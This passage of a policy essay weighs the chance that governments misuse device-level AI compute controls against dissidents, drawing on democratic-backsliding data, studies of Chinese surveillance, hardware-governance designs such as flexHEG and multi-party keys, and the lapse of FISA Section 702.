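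That result assumes that capture in one country is independent of capture in the others, which is false. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005, so declines come in waves. If systems were captured either in all 20 democracies or in none, the chance of any capture would drop back to 26%, and the real figure lies somewhere between the two. The expected number of captured systems is about five out of 20 in either case. This number is more useful for assessing a worldwide ban, because with 92 autocracies taking part, at least one government is certain to be abusive anyway.

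### How often a willing government takes office

Researchers record when democracies start to decline, though nobody records when governments willing to misuse device controls come to power. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted a decline when a country's score fell by at least 0.01 in a year and eventually by at least 0.10 in total. Between 1993 and 2019, 59 declines began in 2,188 country-years of otherwise stable democracy, or 2.7% a year. Democracy broke down completely in 36 cases, about 1.6% a year on the same base.

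The rate at which declines begin is the better stand-in for h, because a government can turn surveillance on its opponents without ending democracy. Poland did so with Pegasus, and V-Dem counts it among the countries that declined without breaking down. The rate is still a rough proxy. Spain used spyware on supporters of Catalan independence, yet it is not among the 44 countries that V-Dem lists as declining in 2025. Some governments that erode democracy might also never use a device register.

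The risk also differs widely from the average in some countries. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated the yearly risk of breakdown from each country's income, growth, years as a democracy and similar factors. For the United States he got 0.04%, 0.07% and 0.6% on three measures of democracy, and practically zero on a fourth. Leaving aside foreign occupation, he found that no democracy with an income above about $26,000 a head had ever failed, and neither had any democracy more than 52 years old. On one measure, 73% of breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for under 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 a head. *Why Democracies Survive*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay on breakdowns from 1920 to 2019, likewise concludes that rich industrial democracies are very likely to endure.

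Treisman wrote before 2025, when the US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by 24% and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. The index covers checks on the executive and civil liberties as well as the quality of elections. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger fall in one year, and five of those falls followed military coups. Kaufman (2025), a political scientist, argues that even if the United States is an exception among rich countries, the rise of far-right populist parties in Western Europe points to significant risks for other established democracies.

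This doesn't refute Treisman, because he estimated the risk of breakdown and V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy. Its scores for elections held steady, though V-Dem updates some of them only in national election years. But for device enforcement the relevant event is a government that concentrates power and wants to use it, and that can evidently happen in a country where the models put the risk of breakdown near zero. The models have missed in other places too. Using only income and the strength of the state, Treisman's model predicted 19 breakdowns worldwide between 2000 and 2018 on V-Dem's measure, and there were 40. (It did much better on the other measures, and adding growth and past instability raised the V-Dem prediction to 46.)

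A yearly rate also leaves out the governments already in office. Of the 87 democracies at the end of 2025, 13 were declining. If the system were switched on tomorrow, about 15% of democracies would already have a government of the worrying kind, and the chance of capture there would depend only on s.

### How often the safeguards fail

One way to estimate s is to look at how often a country's institutions stop a decline once it has started. Boese and colleagues found that 36 of the 47 declines that began after 1992 and had finished by 2019 ended in breakdown (77%). A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem, with data up to 2023, gives 41 of 49 (84%). Both figures leave out declines still under way, which may end better. Of the 28 democracies in decline in 2025, counting those that had already failed during the same decline, 15 had broken down (54%). Most of the other 13 began declining too recently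 to tell how they will end.

Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but no more likely to survive once they had. In the formula, wealth seems to lower h and leave s about the same. Democracies with strong courts did better on both.

These figures describe the failure of a whole political system. A safeguard on a single system could fail more easily, as court approval did in Poland and the health-code rules did in Henan. It could also hold up better, as public opposition did in India and Singapore's limits on contact-tracing data appear to have done. A fair range for s is 30% to 80%, with 50% as a middle value, but this is a judgement from a few cases.

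The spyware record gives a rough check on the product hs, because a known political use of Pegasus means that a government was willing and that its safeguards failed. Three of 14 EU buyers are known to have used it politically in about six years, a rate of 3.9% a year, though the sample is so small that the uncertainty runs from 0.9% to 11%. At 3.9% a year, 70% of these countries would misuse the system within 30 years. That is almost certainly too high, because the governments most inclined to abuse spyware would have bought and abused it quickly, and the rest would be slower. The estimate also uses a low threshold for misuse, since a few dozen wrongly chosen targets are enough to count.

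### A range of estimates

The table combines these numbers for three kinds of democracy. The h for a rich democracy is higher than Treisman's estimates of breakdown because a government can misuse the system without democracy breaking down. The h for a young or poor democracy is above the world average because breakdowns are more common there.

| Democracy | h | s | hs | Capture within 10 years | Capture within 30 years |
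|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and long established | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |
| Average | 2.7% | 50% | 1.35% | 13% | 33% |
| Young or poor | 4% | 80% | 3.2% | 28% | 62% |

A single democracy's chance of capture within 30 years is between 10% and 60%, with a central guess of about one in three. If the average rate applied to all 87 democracies, around 29 would be captured within those 30 years.

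How long the system runs matters as much as anything in the table. At the average rate, a programme that ran from 2027 to 2040 would carry a 16% risk, and one that lasted 50 years would carry 49%. This is one reason it matters whether Plan A's timetable is realistic, and it adds weight to Matthew Barnett's worry about pauses with no fixed end. The risk would begin only when a government extended enforcement to personal devices, which might be many years after a ban on large data-centre training. That delay would shorten the exposure, but it would also mean that the system went to whatever governments existed by then, and the number of democracies has fallen from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025. Our World in Data notes that earlier declines, in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, eventually reversed, so this one may not continue.

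### Recovery is common but seldom lasts

The formula treats capture as permanent, but many countries recover. V-Dem's brief reports that since 1994, 54% of democratic breakdowns have ended in a return to democracy. On average, the countries that recovered stopped declining within about five years. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country returned to its earlier level of democracy after declining for more than a decade.

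Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examined what happened after countries returned to democracy. Before 1994, 82% of recoveries lasted at least five years. Since then only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. V-Dem's brief and this essay agree that countries recover but disagree about whether a recovery tells you much. The later evidence favours the essay's more pessimistic view.

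One reason Bianchi and colleagues give applies directly to an off-switch. Coalitions that defeat an authoritarian leader often keep the powers they inherit, because those powers help any government stay in office. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema was jailed on trumped-up treason charges before he won the presidency in 2021. His government first decriminalised criticism of the president, but later stopped opposition parties from organising and brought in a cybercrime law that led the US embassy to warn American citizens in the country. A leader in that position who inherited a working register of computers might use it with more restraint than his predecessor, but it would be surprising if he dismantled it.

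### What the system would add to existing powers

A government that has turned against its opponents can already tap phones, buy spyware and cut off the internet. The extra harm from a device system therefore depends on whether better surveillance changes what such governments do. Most of the careful research on that comes from China.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition software. Police bought more of it after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. Because police buy the software where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with and without it wouldn't show whether it worked. The researchers instead used the weather, since some weather makes people more likely to gather and protest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already built up more facial recognition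 than in those where they had less. AI bought by other parts of local government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the difference came from wealth or general modernisation. Police departments with more of the software also went on to hire fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

That last finding suggests that software can replace some of the officers that repression used to need. Beraja and colleagues add that they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. The measure of unrest also comes from a database compiled from news reports, so if police with better tools became better at keeping protests out of the news, the effect would look bigger than it was.

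Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examined an older system, the Golden Shield Project, which gave Chinese police population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. The government introduced it county by county from 2001, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had completed the system with changes over the same period in counties that had not. Where the system was introduced, public security spending and the number of political prisoners rose, while spending on welfare, farming and other public goods fell.

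Xu's explanation is that dictators usually don't know who their determined opponents are, because people hide their views. They have to buy off everybody with public services so that moderates won't join the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them costs less than buying off everybody. The theory covers stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or mineral revenue. It implies that better information makes ordinary citizens worse off even if the police never arrest them, because the government has less need to keep them content. Counties that expected trouble might have adopted the system sooner and made more arrests even without it. Xu tested for that in several ways, and the results held.

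Digital monitoring may also provoke less resentment than in-person surveillance. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust and to the regime's legitimacy. If that holds outside universities, a silent scan of every laptop would reduce support for a government less than the phone searches that people in Xinjiang complained about.

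In a 2020 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Anita Gohdes compared killings by the Syrian regime across areas with different levels of internet access. A larger share of the killings were targeted, rather than indiscriminate, where people had better access, probably because the security forces used their communications to find them. This is a correlation in the middle of a war, so other differences between the areas could explain part of it.

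This is decent evidence that better information leads authoritarian governments to arrest more of the people they fear and may help them prevent protests. All of it comes from two dictatorships, and none of it concerns compulsory software on personal devices. In Xinjiang, which was heavily policed, the phone app added fairly little. By contrast, a newly captured democracy would have ordinary numbers of police, opponents who had never needed to hide, and an existing register of their computers.

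Whether the system is worth having depends on the size of this addition. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, extending controls to personal computers did more harm than good once it raised the chance of lasting repression by more than five percentage points. Not every capture counts toward those five points, because some captured governments would have become repressive without the system and others will lose the next election. For a person in the average democracy, with a 33% chance of capture, the system would reach the threshold if it turned about 15% of captures into lasting repression that would not otherwise have happened. The figure is 58% in a rich, long-established democracy and 8% in a young or poor one.

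Nobody has measured that percentage, but it could easily reach 15% if the system slows recovery. V-Dem's brief lists mass protest and broad opposition coalitions among the most common factors in reversing a decline, and countries that succeeded usually did so within one electoral cycle, or four to six years. A government that could quietly disable organisers' laptops would need to delay its opponents by only a few years to pass the point after which countries rarely recover.

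### What could make the estimate wrong

Several things would make the estimates too high:

- The cases behind s are the ones that made the news, so real safeguards may work better than they look.
- An AI rule could be much narrower than the purposes that justified spyware, which would leave a bad government less to work with.
- V-Dem relies on expert opinion, and its measure shows more decline than most. Treisman argues that alarm about democracy has run ahead of the evidence, and that the weak economies and new institutions of recent democracies explain almost all of the decline. On that view h should fall as the survivors get richer and older.

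Others would make them too low:

- Hidden abuse never enters the record, and outsiders would find it harder to spot a misused licence than spyware.
- The 2.7% comes from 1993 to 2019, and the pace may have picked up since. V-Dem identified ten new declining countries in its latest data, at least six of them democracies when the slide began. Six out of about 90 would be close to 7% in one year, although some of those declines started earlier and V-Dem has only now recognised them.
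- A ban could outlast 30 years, and the risk keeps growing for as long as the system exists.
- The system itself could raise h. Being able to switch off any computer in the country makes holding office more valuable to exactly the people who would misuse it.
- AI is getting better at reading what surveillance collects. Polish officers had to go through the messages of the people they watched, which limited how many they could follow. A language model can sort millions of messages and pick out the people who are planning a strike. A ban on superintelligence would leave the models that can do this in use.

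## Limits built into the hardware and its keys

The central estimate of a one-in-three chance of capture assumed that safeguards fail half the time once a government willing to misuse the system takes office. Good hardware design could lower that failure rate. It could also make capture less useful, because officials cannot make a device do something it has no means of doing.

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out of the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research funder. They had data centres in mind, but the same design choices would determine what someone who took control of the enforcement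 system could do with a person's laptop.

### Which devices the rules reach

A government can't use an AI rule to switch off a phone that contains no enforcement function. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore want enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices. Plan A also exempts consumer machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six include a kill-switch or an expiring licence. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

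If governments ever dropped the exemption, they could still limit the rules to one part of the machine. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a valid licence could lose a single capability, such as fast memory transfers, and keep the rest. If an official let the licence on a laptop's graphics processor lapse, the owner would lose games and video editing but could still write, make calls and publish. Officials could not then use the AI rules to silence an editor. Limiting the rules this way would be harder on a phone, where one chip usually handles graphics, AI and everything else.

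### What a device can report

The police can't learn what someone reads from a device that reports only one number. Petrie and colleagues describe how a data centre could use monitoring processors that each count the arithmetic their chip performs and attach a signed receipt to the result. The processors combine the receipts into one statement, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. An inspector learns that the developer stayed under the limit, but not the exact total or the training data.

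If each chip kept only a running total, some operations could be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the study, avoids this by keeping a separate count for each contributing chip. For a cluster of a million chips, the whole list would take up about 30 megabytes.

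Location reports can be narrow too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device could measure its own distance from a trusted server and report only that it is in a permitted area. Such measurements usually locate a device only to within a country, though a nearby server could make them much more precise. If the device doesn't identify itself when it contacts the server, the operator can't follow a particular person to a protest or refuse to respond to that person's phone.

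These methods work only for rules that can be checked with a number. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip used to search for software flaws can't detect whether its owner intends to repair or exploit them. A regulator could check a limit on computation with a narrow report, but a ban on "dangerous research" would give the regulator a reason to ask for the owner's files.

In the original flexHEG idea, from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, devices would enforce the rules themselves and report nothing, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this, because nobody could trust such new devices without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Keeping such a register is one of the functions most dangerous to dissidents,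 and even the designers most concerned about privacy expected early versions to need one.

### Monitors outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares security features built into chips with separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. Built-in features could give the clearest view of a chip's work, but the inspector has to trust the chip's maker. Separate devices, such as taps on the cables between chips and sensors that measure power use, could be fitted to existing hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one such sensor, attached to an Nvidia H200.

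A separate sensor is also a better option for people worried about repression. A power meter that only takes readings can't switch off the machine or open a file, and people can remove it when the law changes. A function inside the chip stays there after the law is repealed, so a later government could use it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a gateway for the kind of inspection described earlier, in which the inspector receives only fingerprints and later asks to check a random sample of the records. The gateway would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. An optical splitter would give the data centre's operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaking out. With 3,200 random checks, the inspector would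 have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The splitter is the part most worth adopting in a personal device, because it would let owners, or experts they trust, see everything the device sent about them. The people who had to install Jingwang in Xinjiang could not see what it sent about them.

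The rest of the design is poorly suited to homes. A household that stored all its traffic for inspection would be keeping a full record of its online life that the police could seize. Power readings are also more open to abuse in a home than in a data centre, as Xinjiang's electricity alerts showed.

### Orders for everybody and orders for one person

Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules that apply to every device from "discretionary" mechanisms, which let an authority decide about a particular one. Selective enforcement needs discretionary mechanisms. If devices accepted only rules addressed to all machines of the same type, a minister who wanted to disable an opposition party's computers would have to disable every other computer of that type too. The damage from doing so would be a restraint, as it was to some extent during Iran's internet shutdowns.

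Most licensing designs tie each licence to a particular chip. In the one that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence names its chip so that an owner can't use it on many. This is a sensible measure against cheating, but it also lets the authority refuse a licence to one owner.

Aarne and Petrie mention a compromise called region locking, in which a device works only if it can confirm that it is near an approved server. Whoever runs the servers can shut off devices in a particular place but can't single out one device. This would protect an individual editor but still let a government cut off a rebellious province, as India did in Kashmir.

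If the authority gave up orders against single devices, it couldn't remotely stop a forbidden training run in somebody's house and would have to send the police. The delay seems acceptable if a run takes weeks, but much less so if it takes hours.

### How many people must sign

Multi-party authorisation means a command works only if several independent key holders sign it. The flexHEG designs use it for updates and licences, and Baker and colleagues recommend it for any monitoring system that can also enforce rules.

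Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and each has a 20% chance of being captured while the system exists. If one body could give orders alone, the chance of misuse would be 20%. If four of the five must sign, misuse requires the capture of at least four:

5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.0067, or about 0.7%

The same rule also blocks some proper orders. Suppose each holder has a 20% chance of withholding consent from a legitimate order, perhaps because it disagrees or can't be reached in time. The order fails if two or more withhold:

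1 − 0.8^5 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4 = 0.26, or about 26%

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance of misuse | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

If any one of the five key holders could act alone, misuse would be more than three times as likely as with a single key holder. Adding key holders reduces this risk only if the rule also requires more signatures.

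These figures assume that the five key holders are captured independently. If they are always captured together, for instance because one president appoints all of them, the chance of misuse returns to 20% however many signatures are required. Even a 5% chance that one event captures all five raises the four-signature rule's failure rate from 0.7% to 5.3%, if each holder's total risk is still 20%. Five agencies in one government therefore provide much weaker protection than the table suggests.

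In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a split key for the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. But both agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, belonged to the executive branch, so a president who controlled one would probably control the other.

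The Clipper chip's encryption method was also secret, which kept outside experts from checking it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that people could use the encryption without giving the government access. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

### When permission lapses

With expiring licences, someone who has captured the licensing system only has to refuse to sign renewals to shut devices down. This matters a great deal because Petrie and colleagues consider expiring licences the only reliable form of remote off-switch.

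If four of the five holders must sign each renewal, any two captured holders can switch off an editor's laptop by refusing to sign. The chance that at least two are captured is 26%, higher than the chance that a single body would be. To bring the chance back down to 0.7%, a licence must renew whenever any two of the five sign, so that a captor needs four holders to block it. Aarne and Petrie suggest going further and keeping a device running if any one of a set of major states signs. All of those states would then have to refuse before anyone's machine stopped, but a single lenient state could also keep a violator's machine running.

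Petrie and colleagues also mention the opposite rule, in which a licence needs signatures from all or most of a group of governments. That would be good for starting a huge training run but bad for keeping a phone switched on.

The harm also depends on what an unlicensed device can still do. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an AI chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. An H100 at 1% can do about 10^13 operations a second, which is plenty for writing an article, but an ordinary laptop cut to 1% might be useless. So a minimum for personal devices would have to be a fixed amount of computing, not a percentage.

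Petrie and colleagues call such a minimum a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could always run any program, and authorities could mark some programs as permanently allowed. Officials then could not use a lapsed licence to silence someone or use the AI rules to ban a small messaging app.

Nobody could reliably repair a flaw in a minimum that the authorities can't change. *Technical Options* adds that a generous minimum would weaken the AI controls, while a very low one would protect hardly anybody. The problem would be worst if home computers could train dangerous AI, which is the situation that might lead a government to monitor them at all. A guarantee that people could run any program on a home computer would then also protect the dangerous training. The minimum would have to allow particular kinds of work instead, and somebody would have to decide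 which ones.

By contrast, Scher and colleagues propose powering off chips in declared facilities whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance about how they are used. That is a reasonable default for a data centre with lawyers and a way to contact the regulator. Applied to homes, it would make every owner prove their innocence before using their computer.

### Why updates are the weakest point

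Most of these limits would be written in software, so whoever controls the updates could remove them. An update could abolish the guaranteed minimum. It could also change who approves later updates, as *Technical Options* points out. If four of five key holders signed an emergency update that let one ministry approve all later ones, the chance of misuse would from then on depend on that ministry alone. Anyone trying to take over the system would therefore have to get past the other holders only once.

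The authority can't simply forbid updates, so the designers focus on who approves them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the key holders must sign each update, which lasts perhaps three months. If no replacement arrives, the device locks. A disagreement between governments could therefore shut down everybody's chips, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old version. But if there are only three key holders, two of them could then threaten to disable the third's chips.

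Designers have suggested several ways to restrict updates, and each gives up something.

- **Leave out the connection.** If the monitoring circuit has no link to the device's storage, microphone or location receiver, no update to that circuit can make it read files or follow the owner. This is the strongest protection. Ansari describes a design for counting circuits that would take up less than 1% of an H100. But a flexHEG's monitoring processor reads everything going to and from the chip, because it has to be able to check rules that nobody has written yet. The flexibility that makes it attractive in a data centre is a good reason to keep it out of phones.
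- **Separate numbers from functions.** *Technical Options* suggests that a small majority could adjust a limit within a fixed range, while changes to the whole system would need a larger one. Officials could then lower the AI threshold every year without getting a chance to add a file scanner.
- **Allow only looser rules.** Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet. It would stop a later government from adding surveillance, but AI limits may have to get stricter. If the compute needed for dangerous AI falls threefold a year, a ratchet meant to last five years would have to start with a limit 243 times stricter than the first year requires.
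- **Forbid certain future rules.** The device would reject any update that made it report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably can't do this, because engineers would have to define "reporting" or "backdoor" precisely and write the permanent layer of software correctly the first time. They add that the people with the power to set the rules might not agree to tie their own hands.

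### When outsiders take over the state's access

A system built for one government can end up serving another. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. According to *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article in *IEEE Spectrum* by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, the intruders installed software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and used the wiretap function that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had included for the police.

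Vodafone had not bought the software for managing legal wiretaps, but its exchanges already contained the underlying wiretapping function. The company found the intrusion in early 2005, after text messages started to fail, and the public did not learn of it until February 2006. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence.

The victims in this case were Greece's own leaders, and the Greek government had not turned its wiretap system against anyone. A dormant function in every phone would be a similar target, even in countries whose governments never meant to use it.

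Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, carried out the American breach that Ball cited against monitored chips. It broke into at least nine American telecoms companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen call records and read the private communications of a small number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. They did not depend only on the wiretap systems, so the case doesn't show that legal access caused the breach. But that access gave them more to steal, and a foreign service with such data might learn whom the police were investigating.

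An AI enforcement authority would hold similar secrets, such as the register of devices and the list of owners under suspicion. Multi-party authorisation would help protect its commands, since a thief with one key couldn't issue an order that needed four. It wouldn't protect the register from theft, and the only sure way to keep a foreign service from stealing a list of device owners is not to compile one.

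### Software and orders that anybody can check

The Greek intruders relied on nobody noticing that the exchanges were running extra software. Open firmware makes that harder to hide, because the authority publishes the code. Publication alone doesn't prove that the device runs that code. For that, the firmware has to be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file as the official update. If the files differ, somebody has changed something. The Tor Browser, which many dissidents use, has been reproducible for years.

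The hardware must be open to inspection too, since a chip might not match its published design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

A public log would prevent secret orders to devices. Each device would accept an update or command only if it appeared in a list that anybody could read and nobody could quietly edit. The police couldn't send a special version to one journalist's phone without leaving a record. Web browsers already use this idea. Since 2018, Chrome has required new website certificates, the files that prove a site's identity, to appear in public logs, which makes it much harder to impersonate a site unnoticed. The Russian messenger MAX has no such rule, so its developer, VK, can secretly change how it treats a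 single account.

Logs protect less well against the misuse of expiring licences, because a refusal to renew produces no command to record. Petrie and colleagues note that it is easy to prove that somebody issued a licence but much harder to prove that nobody did. A useful log would therefore have to record each refusal as an order. It should identify the device by a code that only the owner recognises, or it would become a public list of suspects.

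Openness would expose secret changes, but a government could still publish a repressive update and force people to install it. Xinjiang's authorities, for example, announced their phone app with posters.

### What exists so far

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for AI rules and rated how close each one was to use. These are the main parts of the designs above, as they stood in 2026:

| Part | State of development |
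|---|---|
| Signed firmware and a unique secret key in each chip | On sale in Nvidia's H100 |
| Licences that unlock chip functions | On sale from Intel, for commercial features |
| Location checks by software | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Gateway that sends only fingerprints | Design only |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research |
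| Multi-party control of training runs | No prototype |
| Ban on certain future updates | Probably infeasible in early versions |

Ansari cites an estimate that secure counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. *Technical Options* estimates that $10 million to $100 million could pay for a working flexHEG for leading AI chips. Nobody appears to have made a similar plan for phones or laptops.

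The parts that help an authority identify and locate chips are closest to use, while those that would restrain the authority are mostly still proposals. American legislation is moving in the same order. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring a security mechanism. An act aimed only at smuggled AI chips has little need for split keys or a guaranteed minimum. But if a government later extended the system to home computers in a hurry, it would have location checks ready and no tested way to split the keys.

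## Courts, legislatures, manufacturers and rival states as checks

Splitting the keys to an enforcement system helps only if some of the key holders can refuse the government. Courts, legislatures, oversight boards, phone makers and foreign powers might be able to. All of them have restrained officials at some time, but mostly under governments that tolerated it, and a government that had captured the enforcement system would not.

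### Powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them

A sunset clause makes a power lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. An abusive government then has to win a vote to keep the power, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to win one to remove it. The record of such clauses is mixed:

| Power | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months | Renewed or re-enacted for 26 years, then replaced by a permanent law |
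| Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, 2001 (business and phone records) | Four years | Renewed several times, narrowed in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
| Canada's preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, 2001 | Five years | Lapsed in 2007, restored in 2013 |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 2008 | Four and a half years | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024, lapsed in 2026 |
| France's state of emergency, 2015 | Twelve days | Extended six times, then partly moved into ordinary law |

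Of these five powers, lawmakers renewed four at least once, and three lapsed at some point. These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and few people notice a temporary power that ends on time. Most of Britain's emergency Covid law, for example, expired on schedule in 2022.

French officials used temporary emergency powers against protesters. The government declared a state of emergency after attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, allowing officials to confine people to their homes without a judge's approval. Within weeks they had put 24 climate activists under house arrest during the UN climate summit in Paris, and France's highest administrative court let the orders stand. By May 2017 Amnesty International had counted 639 orders barring specific people from demonstrations, 574 of them connected with protests against a labour law. The emergency ended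 that November, after parliament had written milder versions of several powers into ordinary law. These were also due to expire, but parliament postponed the date and then made them permanent in 2021.

The American case went differently. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans. The FBI misused this data. An opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves this work in secret, described searches for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's killing and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, though one hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 figure. Section 702's approaching expiry date gave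 the FBI a strong reason to improve.

Congress renewed the law in 2024, after an amendment requiring a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. In April 2026 members of both parties again insisted on a warrant rule and allowed only a short extension, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026). The law lapsed in June for the first time since 2008, as EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). The lapse was significant, since the government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (Michigan Public, 2026).

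Distrust of the people in charge was a large part of why Section 702 lapsed. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Trump also said he would oppose any extension that did not come with his election bill, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*. A sunset clause exists for the first situation, in which lawmakers have come to fear whoever now holds the power.

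But the surveillance continued after the law lapsed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders issued before the lapse stay valid until they expire. The court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies may continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. Companies must still comply, and the court can punish those that refuse. Two senior Republican senators also asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress began.

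A sunset clause for device-level AI enforcement would therefore have to take effect in the devices, so that computers stopped requiring licences on the day the law lapsed. But an AI ban could then lapse because a dispute over an election bill blocked its renewal. Lawmakers could limit the damage by putting the expiry date only on the rules for personal devices and leaving the data-centre rules in place.

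### Courts and boards that depend on the government for information

A court that must approve surveillance in advance can prevent harm. In January 2025 the US surveillance court refused to let the government use a proposed technique because the use did not meet the law's requirements, according to the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2025). But the court normally hears only the government's side. Polish judges had the same problem with Pegasus spyware, when officials misled them about what they were approving.

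Publication is supposed to make up for that. ODNI (2025) released the court's March 2025 opinion that September. The March 2026 opinion was due for release by 13 September, but *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was still secret in late November. Senator Ron Wyden says the court "found major compliance problems", and EPIC has sued to obtain the opinion. The Cato Institute (2026), which had asked for the FBI's records of rule-breaking, learned that the first 128 pages would arrive on 15 August, two months after the law was due to expire. Citizens therefore had to judge the law without the best evidence about how officials had used it.

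Oversight boards are easier to disable than courts. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members from both parties, who serve six-year terms. In 2014 the board found that the government's mass collection of phone records had no sound legal basis, and it could not identify any terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the mass collection the following year. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended that a court approve the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data, but Congress did not adopt the recommendation.

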